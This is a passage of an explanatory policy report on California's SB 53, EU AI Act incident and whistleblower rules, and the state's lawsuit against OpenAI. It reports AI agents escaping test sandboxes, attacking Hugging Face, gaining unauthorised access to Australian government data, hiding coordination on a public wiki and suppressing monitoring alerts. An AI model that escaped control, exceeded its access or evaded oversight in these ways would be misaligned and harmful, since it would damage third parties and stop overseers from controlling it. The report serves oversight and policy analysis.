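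The Code lists public forums among the places a company may monitor to learn how people and programs use its models. It also requires companies to consider near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) when they identify risks or decide whether their safety framework still works. A near miss can also oblige a company to update its model report, so the AI Office might learn of one even if the company had no duty to file an incident report.

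The wiki researchers could have used Cal OES's portal, since SB 53 lets the public submit reports. But they would have had to argue that the episode was a critical safety incident, with no injury to cite and little evidence about what the agents had concealed from OpenAI. Publishing their findings was a better way to get an answer. It led journalists to question the Commission, and OpenAI has since announced a framework for reporting incidents faster.

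### Attempts to widen SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047. He has a good case on incident reporting. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model autonomously doing things that no user had asked for. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the Hugging Face attack increased that risk, but the lack of injuries would not have exempted it from reporting.

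In September, Wiener and two lawmakers from New York and Illinois called the models' behaviour a "warning shot". KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they asked the leading companies to agree on a common pace of development, with independent verification. They presented this as a response to the speed of events, not a replacement for legislation.

OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a 21 August post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to stop models from getting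 around internal controls.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. Some reports say the company had previously opposed SB 53. Diario TI is more cautious, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom argued against fragmented regulation without naming the bill.

The proposal would close part of the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. It does not depend on injury, and the words "could bypass" might cover an attempt that failed. Mandatory monitoring would also make it harder for a company to avoid its reporting duty by failing to notice what its models were doing. But the quoted wording does not say that developers would have to report what their monitoring found. If the legislature adopted the proposal without changing the definition of a critical safety incident,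 a developer could detect another attack like this one and still have no duty to tell Cal OES.

OpenAI's definition also omits some warning signs. The wiki was public, so agents exchanging messages there did not necessarily compromise confidential information. A model that suppressed its developer's alerts without attacking anyone else would also fall outside the definition, although the proposed protections for internal controls might help prevent such suppression.

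OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the proposal. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who said stricter rules could help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused great cost and delay. Those burdens are a reason to adjust monitoring duties to a developer's size and its models' abilities, but they are a weaker objection to requiring a short report about a break-in the developer already knows about.

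There is no public sign that California has widened the reporting duty since then. The legislature's regular session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's post. In November, Ziosi still listed, as one of the remaining tasks, making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### The case for reporting near misses

A high threshold keeps Cal OES from receiving too many reports. AI agents often misunderstand instructions or try actions they are not permitted to take, and officials would learn little about catastrophic risk from most of these failures. If companies had to report all of them within 15 days, officials might miss the few that mattered. Ziosi lists how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make in implementing SB 53.

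Confidentiality is another reason for restraint. A useful report may describe a flaw that other attackers could exploit before the developer or the victim has fixed it. An office also becomes a more attractive target for hackers as it collects more reports. Developers might also write vaguer reports, or test their models less aggressively, if every alarming result created a legal duty and a possible lawsuit.

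Near misses are the main real-world evidence about disasters that have not yet happened. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm in their definition of an incident. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have long been able to report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, and regulators offer them some protection from penalties. AI developers are companies with more to gain from keeping quiet, so a purely voluntary system would probably work less well for them.

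The injury requirement also makes reporting depend partly on luck. The same escape could compromise a company's test data or shut down equipment in a hospital, depending on where the agents went. In both cases, the developer's controls would have failed and its claim that the test environment was secure would be wrong.

According to the complaint in the state's lawsuit over the attack, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but the number would still help an authority judge OpenAI's claims about containment, especially alongside the number of test runs and a description of the worst cases. SB 53's incident rules did not require OpenAI to report a loss of control that hurt nobody, unless the event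 qualified for another reason.

The objections about noise and confidentiality justify treating minor failures differently from serious ones, but they do not justify leaving out an attack on another company because nobody was injured. California could require developers to report promptly whenever a frontier model gains unauthorized access to an outside organisation's systems, and to send technical details once the flaw is fixed. For less serious losses of control, developers could report totals and the number of test runs in the internal risk summaries they already send to Cal OES. The existing exemption from the public records law would protect the details, and Cal OES could publish the combined totals in its annual report.

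## Whistleblower reports

The security researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki could count the edits, but they could not see what the company's monitoring had recorded or who had looked at it. Employees can sometimes see these records. Someone who works on a developer's safety tests can compare the published claim with the logs, internal messages and earlier drafts, and may know that a bad result disappeared between drafts. An outsider trying to prove that a company skipped a promised test usually has none of this evidence.

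Insiders also risk more, because they can lose their jobs and unvested shares, and the company may sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. California and the EU therefore forbid employers to punish certain people for reporting, but the two laws differ in whom they protect and what those people may report.

### Covered employees in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. Most of the chapter protects only covered employees, who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Coverage depends on the employee's job duties, so no incident needs to have happened.

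The act defines these incidents a little more broadly for whistleblowers than for company reports. Theft of a model's weights counts even if it causes only property damage, and the model can be any general-purpose model of a frontier developer, including one below the computation threshold.

It is unclear how many people this covers. LawAI points out that anyone working on information security could qualify, because protecting model weights from theft involves addressing the risk of such an incident. On a narrow reading, only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risk, would qualify. LawAI thinks the language is broad enough to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but expects that a court may have to decide.

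### What they may report, and to whom

A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The employee may also report that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules, for example by making a misleading statement about its safety framework.

In both cases the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows the danger or the breach. This is well short of proof, and an employee whose belief was reasonable but wrong is still protected. Test results in which a model guided beginners through making a virus would probably be enough, but general unease about the speed of development would not.

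Under SB 53, employees can report a breach much more easily than a danger. A reported danger must involve a catastrophic risk, and LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall short. A breach has no such threshold, so an employee can report that the company falsely claimed to have run a test even if the test would have shown the model to be harmless. According to LawAI, SB 53 for the first time lets employees correct what companies say about their safety frameworks, but only by reporting to the authorities.

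The act protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. This list does not include journalists, the public, or Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives the companies' own incident reports.

Covered employees can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Under California Labor Code § 1101 and the sections that follow it, the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate authority, and whoever conducts the initial review must keep the caller's identity confidential. The code has no rule on confidentiality after that review and does not entitle the caller to a reply.

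Frontier developers of any size may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, or adopt or enforce a policy or contract that prevents such reports. They must also tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by informing them in writing at least once a year.

### Anonymous reports inside the company

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report dangers and breaches anonymously within the company. Each month it must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in a report.

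SB 53's internal reporting channel gives insiders a right to regular answers, which outsiders do not have under the act. But the company investigates itself, and the act does not require an independent investigator. LawAI warns that employees may hesitate to use a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company. It also thinks companies could often work out who sent a report, because few people may have access to the channel. The act does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify the sender.

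Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection against retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded suspicion has therefore used the channel properly, yet may have no claim under the law if the company identifies and punishes them.

### Suing over retaliation

If a developer dismisses a researcher three weeks after she reports a breach, she can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A list of redundancies drawn up before her report might be enough.

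A whistleblower who sues over her dismissal can ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and it must consider whether the dismissal would discourage her colleagues from reporting. The order stays in force if the developer appeals, but it does not prevent the developer from disciplining her for unrelated conduct. If she wins, the court may make the developer pay her reasonable legal fees.

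When a whistleblower sues over her dismissal, the judge decides why the developer dismissed her. The truth of the developer's safety claim may matter as evidence, but she can win even if the claim was true, provided she had reasonable cause to believe it was false.

### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which is older than SB 53, protects employees in every industry. They may report a suspected violation of any state or federal law to any government agency, so a report to Cal OES that a developer has broken SB 53 qualifies. They may also refuse to take part in a violation. An employer may not punish employees because it expects them to report something or because they are related to a whistleblower. The rules on the burden of proof and temporary court orders are the same as in SB 53.

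SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee from any department can now report one under this law as a violation of a state statute.

The general law does not protect an employee who reports a danger without suspecting a violation. It also lets employers enforce their rules on trade secrets, whereas SB 53's section on covered employees contains no such exception. Much of what employees know about a frontier model is arguably a trade secret. Federal law shields people from trade-secret liability if they disclose information in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation, but this immunity does not stop an employer from dismissing them. An employee who relies on the general law would be wise to describe the violation without attaching technical files.

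### The EU's Whistleblower Directive

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so details differ between countries.

The directive protects a much wider group than SB 53 does. It covers employees in any role, self-employed people, shareholders, managers, trainees, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also covers people who have left the job in which they learned of the breach. To be protected, anyone who reports must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of the laws the directive covers.

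If a person suffers a disadvantage after making a report, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must show that it had justified grounds. A confidentiality agreement cannot take these rights away if the person reasonably thought the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

Unlike SB 53, the directive protects people who go public if they have first reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The directive has no separate category for dangers that do not involve a breach. But the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who knows of a serious risk that the company is ignoring will often have reason to suspect a breach too.

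### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can report violations in any EU language and attach documents. They can remain anonymous and still answer officials' questions through a secure inbox.

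The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, advised the EU AI Office on the policies for its whistleblowing tool. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes how the Office handles reports. Three staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and to report on the outcome within three months, or six at most. It makes no such promise to companies that complain under Article 89. AIWI says it cannot verify these protections in practice.

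In its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but little assurance of legal protection. The Commission warned in its published answers, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), that no law yet protected people from being punished by their employers for breaking non-disclosure agreements by reporting a breach of the Act. AIWI disagreed in part, arguing that the AI Act is a product-safety law and that the directive already covered such laws. The dispute could still matter to someone who used the tool before August 2026.

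People outside the EU can also use the tool, but AIWI understands the directive to protect only people whose contracts are under EU law. That would exclude most staff at the Californian headquarters of OpenAI or Anthropic. California's own law may not protect them either, because SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign authorities, and the state's general whistleblower law protects reports about violations of state or federal law, not EU law. An employee in San Francisco who sends the AI Office evidence of a breach of the AI Act may therefore have to rely on anonymity. AIWI suggests that some American insiders could gain protection from the US Securities and Exchange Commission if their evidence shows that the company misled shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure.

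### Four people who know about the same false claim

A hypothetical large frontier developer in San Francisco promises in its framework that staff review the logs of every test run involving hacking tools. It states in its latest transparency report that it followed the framework, but four people discover that nobody has looked at the logs of night-time runs for three months.

A safety researcher whose job is to keep models inside the test environment is almost certainly a covered employee. She has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its framework and misled the public, so she does not need to show that anyone could have died. SB 53 protects her if she tells the Attorney General, her manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, and the general law protects a report to Cal OES. Neither law expressly protects her if she gives the logs to a newspaper.

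Her position would be weaker if the company had openly dropped the promise from its framework. She would then have no broken commitment to report and would have to show that unread logs created a specific and substantial danger. If she worked in Paris under a French contract, the directive would protect her only if she reasonably believed that the AI Act applied. That could be hard to judge because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing before a model reaches the market.

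A product engineer who designs the company's billing pages sees a message about the logs in a shared chat. He is probably not a covered employee, but the general law lets him report to a government agency or to his manager that the company broke its framework. If he attached the logs, the company could accuse him of disclosing trade secrets. The company might also deny him access to the anonymous channel, since SB 53 requires the channel only for covered employees. LawAI argues that if he uses the channel to report a breach, the general law protects him, because the people who run it have authority to investigate.

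Neither Californian statute would clearly protect the engineer if he knew that a model was dangerous but had no reason to suspect a violation. In the EU, his role would not matter, but he would still need to suspect a breach of the AI Act.

**An external evaluator** who learns about the logs while testing the model under contract has no protection under SB 53. The California Assembly described an earlier version of the bill that covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them before it passed. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from going to its board, a regulator or the public, even when there is an imminent risk of mass harm.

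A tester who is not formally employed by the developer still has a few arguments for protection. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is really an employee. California's general whistleblower law also treats a business that takes workers from a labour contractor as an employer, which could help a tester hired through a staffing agency. If the tester is an employee of an independent laboratory in California, the same law might stop the laboratory from punishing her for reporting the developer, since its text does not require the violation to be her own employer's. But the developer could still end its contract with the laboratory.

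Evaluators are much better protected in the EU. The directive covers contractors and their staff, and it forbids retaliation against a company connected with the whistleblower, such as cancelling its contract. Protection is less certain when an American laboratory tests a model for an American developer that also sells it in Europe. On AIWI's reading, the laboratory's staff could use the tool, but EU law would not protect them from retaliation.

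**A former employee** hears about the logs in his last week and reports them two months later. SB 53 does not mention former employees. If he signed a contract on his last day that forbade him to contact the Attorney General, he could argue that it was illegal because he was still a covered employee then. That argument would be harder to make about a settlement he signed after leaving. The general law forbids a new employer to punish him for a report he made in his previous job, but he made this report after leaving that job. The directive clearly protects former employees, and the Commission's answers on the tool list them among its users.

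### Criticisms of the Californian law

Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that SB 53 could discourage the whistleblowers it is supposed to protect. She objects that it leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work does not directly address critical safety incidents. She also calls the thresholds of 50 victims and $1 billion arbitrary and hard to prove, and expects companies to contest every qualification in court. LawAI notes that New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

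Some of these objections overstate the difficulty. Luskin writes that whistleblowers would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, but the act requires only reasonable cause to believe so. Those thresholds also do not apply to someone who reports a breach. Her list of critical safety incidents omits deception by a model, which counts even if it causes no injury or damage. The objection about contractors is much harder to answer, because evaluators often know more about a model's dangers than most of the developer's staff, and lawmakers deliberately removed contractors from the bill.

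Luskin also finds the remedies unclear. SB 53 does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and it does not stop companies from sending disputes to private arbitration. She acknowledges that California case law already lets employees sue if an employer dismisses them contrary to public policy. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) likewise treats the court orders available under the act as an addition to existing remedies. Employees can therefore seek compensation, but may first have to pay a lawyer to argue which law provides it.

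She prefers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security vulnerability or a violation in good faith, without requiring a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It would also set out full remedies and override arbitration agreements.

LawAI's main criticism of the remedies is that the penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million. The general law awards the penalty to the employee, and a successful claim for lost salary and shares could cost the company far more. A temporary order that keeps the employee in her job may matter more to the company than either. LawAI accepts that lawsuits could deter companies even though the penalty does not.

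SB 53's own section does not protect a whistleblower's relatives, but the general law does if the whistleblower reported a violation. Another of LawAI's criticisms, that relatives have no protection, is therefore partly out of date or incomplete. Relatives remain unprotected when the report concerns only a danger. Protection for relatives matters in the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI.

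An employee who reports a danger to the Attorney General cannot yet be sure that the office has the power to respond. LawAI argues that the office has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law. Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's general rules against unfair business practices and public nuisances. If the court accepts those claims, a report of danger could lead to action even when the company has complied with SB 53.

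Insiders also doubt that officials would understand them. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Koch founded AIWI, a whistleblowing charity, and people who answer its surveys may be unusually worried about this. The concern is still reasonable, because an official needs to know what a virus test measures to assess a claim about it. Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert.

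They also suggest that Cal OES could demand detailed risk assessments to reduce reliance on individual employees. The enacted text gives this idea little support, because it requires Cal OES to set up a way of receiving summaries but does not expressly let the office decide what the assessments must contain.

### The public warnings of 2026

The best-known insider warning of the year came in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million people, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, called him a whistleblower in the headline. There is no public indication that he also reported to the Attorney General or the AI Office, or used any other statutory channel.

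Jacob Coxon's warning would have fitted SB 53 badly. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic, so he may not have been a covered employee. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what competitive pressure would lead companies to do. That is a prediction about the industry that does not identify a broken rule, and a court might not consider it specific enough to count as a danger under the act.

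Coxon left before any of his shares had vested, so the company had little to take from him. Colleagues who stay are more exposed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Such an admission from a senior insider can undermine a safety claim even without confidential documents. However, SB 53 does not protect it, because a social media post is not a report to an authority or a superior. Employees who speak publicly in favour of new laws might instead rely on the Labor Code, which bars employers from controlling their political activities.

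Insiders' warnings had become a political issue by the time California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a public reckoning over claims that the technology is developing too fast. There is no public sign that a whistleblower prompted the suit. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint's count of lost agents came from OpenAI itself. The state could still have received confidential help.

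New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has sought out insiders more actively. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*, she issued an industry-wide alert inviting workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. The article predicts that this will lead to more reports from former employees and contractors as well as current staff.

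Neither California nor the AI Office has published figures on whistleblower reports about frontier models. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed. The act does not require the annual report to include reports that other employees make under the general law, or reports made only through a company's anonymous channel.

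## Enforcement against misleading safety statements in California

SB 53 prohibits certain false statements about safety and requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks. Only California's Attorney General can sue a developer for the act's civil penalties. The Attorney General also receives reports from employees and complaints from the public. California's older consumer law prohibits misleading statements by any business, and Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on it when he sued OpenAI in November 2026.

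### When a safety claim becomes unlawful

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety claims, so anyone can compare those claims with what the company did. The law also attaches legal consequences to claims that turn out to be false.

California law prohibits frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers are also prohibited from making such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks.

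The ban also covers statements outside the documents that the act requires, such as those in a blog post or an interview with the chief executive, if they concern catastrophic risk or the framework. A true statement can still mislead. For example, a developer might correctly report that its model refused every request in a weapons test but leave out that users could switch off the refusals with one line of text.

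The act does not define "materially". In other areas of law, courts generally ask whether a statement would matter to a reasonable person's decision. Under that standard, misstating a test's result would be material, but misstating its date probably would not.

The state does not have to prove that the developer meant to deceive. But the ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". An honest but unchecked belief would therefore not be enough. The act does not specify which side must prove good faith, but California courts usually put that burden on the party relying on an exception.

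The exception gives outsiders some influence. Suppose a developer claims after careful testing that its model cannot help an amateur make a virus, and a university team later shows that the model can. The original claim was probably lawful. But if the team sends its results to the developer, using the contact details that every transparency report must contain, and the developer then repeats the claim without looking at them, the repeated claim will be much harder to defend as reasonable.

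A large frontier developer that makes a prohibited statement or fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The act does not explain how to count violations. If a company repeats one false sentence in ten documents, the state could argue for ten penalties and the company for one.

### False claims, broken promises and vague frameworks

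Suppose a large frontier developer about to release a model must decide whether to test how well the model can break into a power station's computers.

A developer makes a false claim if its transparency report says it ran a test that it did not run. The Attorney General needs the report and the developer's test records to prove this, but does not need an expert to judge how dangerous the model is. The developer might avoid a penalty if its staff honestly and reasonably misread the records.

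The developer breaks a promise if its framework commits it to running the test and it releases the model without doing so. It can do this without making a false statement, for example by reporting only the tests it ran. It still violates SB 53, because a large frontier developer must comply with its framework and the good-faith exception covers only statements. The company would probably argue that the framework meant something else or had already changed. Developers have 30 days to publish a material change, so a company could claim that it dropped the test before the release, while the old version was still public. It would need dated internal records to make that convincing.

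A vague framework gives the Attorney General much less to enforce. A developer that promised only "appropriate testing where warranted" can skip a test and say it did not consider the test warranted. The state could challenge the framework itself, because the act also penalises failure to publish a "compliant document", and a compliant framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its danger thresholds. A framework without any thresholds would probably fail this requirement, but one that described them loosely might pass, because the act does not specify how precise the description must be.

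Developers therefore have a legal reason to replace precise commitments with general ones, but they must publish and justify every material change to a framework, so they cannot do this unnoticed. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes the companies for writing the standards they are graded against and calls those standards largely inadequate. The group keeps a public record of changes to the companies' safety policies and of what it considers violations.

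### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The main question in The Midas Project's February 2026 allegation is whether OpenAI broke a promise in its Preparedness Framework, the document on how it handles severe risks, or had worded that promise unclearly. According to Fortune (2026), the framework commits OpenAI not to release a model it rates "high" in any of the framework's risk areas until it has put safeguards in place.

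OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes this coding model as the first the company launched as high-capability in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page for software developers lists safeguards the company applied, including training the model to refuse malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and using automated monitors to redirect suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

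Those measures protect against users who want to misuse the model. The Midas Project complained that, before the release, OpenAI did not appear to have introduced safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities.

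OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the framework's wording ambiguous. In the safety report published with the model, the company said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. A spokesperson said that tests and internal experts' judgement supported this conclusion, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

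The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

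OpenAI's interpretation has a sensible purpose, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer opportunities to carry out a deception and so may need fewer safeguards against one. The company also published its interpretation on release, which would help it defend against a charge of misleading the public.

OpenAI's position is weaker on the duty to follow its framework, where good faith is no defence. If the framework did not mention autonomy as a condition, OpenAI should not have added it in a safety report for one model. It could have changed the framework and published a justification, as SB 53 provides. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. The same approach would be fair here because a developer writes its framework alone, but a framework is not a contract and SB 53 does not require that approach.

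The allegation has had no known legal outcome. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny one. If it had sued, a court could have decided how much freedom developers have to interpret their own rules.

### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta's investigation of OpenAI began with the July attack on Hugging Face and grew to include other incidents. He served the company with an investigative subpoena, a binding demand for information, in September according to the Los Angeles Times, or in October according to IBTimes UK.

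Attorney General Bonta served the subpoena on OpenAI in September, probably on the 30th. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that he served it "yesterday", and Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that his office announced it on Thursday, 1 October. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* puts his statement on the Wednesday, which would mean he served the subpoena on 29 September at the earliest. The October date is probably that of the announcement.

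Bonta filed the lawsuit on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state has not yet named. The complaint makes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

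According to the Attorney General of California, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that these assurances, and others about robust monitoring and secure sandboxes, were misleading. It also alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with models, broke its own internal policies, and continued testing despite evidence that its defences were too weak. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. No court has tested these allegations.

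The timing of those signs matters a great deal. An escape in July does not prove that OpenAI's assurance in May was false at the time, because a well-run test can still go wrong. But the state would have a strong case if the company continued to promise strict control after staff had seen agents outside the sandbox. If staff had missed the signs, the promise of constant oversight would still look doubtful.

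Courts generally hold that no reasonable customer relies on vague praise, such as calling a product excellent. Calling monitoring "robust" comes close to such praise, but "constant oversight" is a factual claim that can be checked against staff rosters and computer logs. Both phrases come from the state's summary, so the court will have to examine OpenAI's own wording.

OpenAI's own warnings could help either side. The complaint argues that the attack was foreseeable because the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI could reply that customers who had read those warnings knew its models were dangerous. That reply would be only partly convincing, because a warning about a danger does not correct a false assurance that the company has it under control.

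OpenAI might also argue that its statements contributed to a public debate, and that the US Constitution protects such speech more strongly than advertising. California's Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had publicly defended working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and the court treated those statements as commercial speech, which the state can restrict if it is false or misleading. The parties settled before a trial. OpenAI's statements about its laboratory resemble Nike's, since both companies were reassuring customers about conditions they could not see.

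The Unfair Competition Law claim also covers OpenAI's conduct. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that the company allowed its agents to access other organisations' systems without authorisation, including non-public data on Australian government websites in June. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a passage that lists deficient safety procedures and misleading statements among the violations of state law. The state could therefore win part of its case even if the court found every statement defensible.

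### The public nuisance claim

A public nuisance in California is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a community or a considerable number of people. The nuisance claim does not depend on whether OpenAI misled anyone.

The state argues that unsafe testing could harm businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. It also accuses OpenAI of interfering with Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organisations and services.

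California has won a large nuisance case before. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a ruling against three lead paint manufacturers, because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. They later agreed to pay $305 million. The state's argument about OpenAI's role is more direct, because OpenAI ran the agents itself, while the paint companies sold a product that others applied.

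But lead paint was already on the walls of many homes. In the OpenAI case, much of the alleged harm is a risk of future attacks, and the organisations known to have suffered break-ins are few compared with the public the state says is in danger. Judges can act against a threatened nuisance, but OpenAI is likely to argue that the threat is too speculative, and may add that it has since strengthened its safeguards. The state will probably cite OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts.

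### Remedies and OpenAI's response

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop violating the law and to test its models safely. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the order would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also seeks restitution of money or property acquired through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from any misconduct.

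It asks for civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The total depends mostly on how the court counts violations. If the court counted one for each of the about 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of agents, each defendant would owe around $200,000. If a million Californians had read a misleading assurance and the court counted one violation per reader, each defendant would owe up to $2.5 billion.

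Judges have discretion over the size of penalties, which can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The court could count the brochures and other sales materials the company had distributed. Violations may be harder to count when a company publishes one blog post and an unknown number of people read it.

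OpenAI is not known to have filed a defence. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri objected that the suit singles the company out, and told the Associated Press that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

Pusateri's objection that rivals face the same technical problem would not excuse a misleading statement, because a company is responsible for its own assurances. The objection is more relevant to the nuisance claim, where the court must decide whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable and can compare it with the practices of other laboratories. The new safeguards cannot make an earlier statement true, but a judge could decide that they make a court order unnecessary.

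The case is at its earliest stage. California defendants normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, and OpenAI could ask the judge to dismiss some or all of the claims before any trial. In his newsletter of 22 November, as covered in Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, Bonta repeats his accusations but reports no further step in court.

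If the case goes forward, the state can use discovery to demand documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath. For anyone who wants to check the company's claims, that could matter more than the penalties, since Bonta says he has learned little from its answers to his subpoenas. OpenAI can ask the judge to keep trade secrets and security details confidential, so the public might not see everything the state obtains.

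### Does the suit rely on SB 53?

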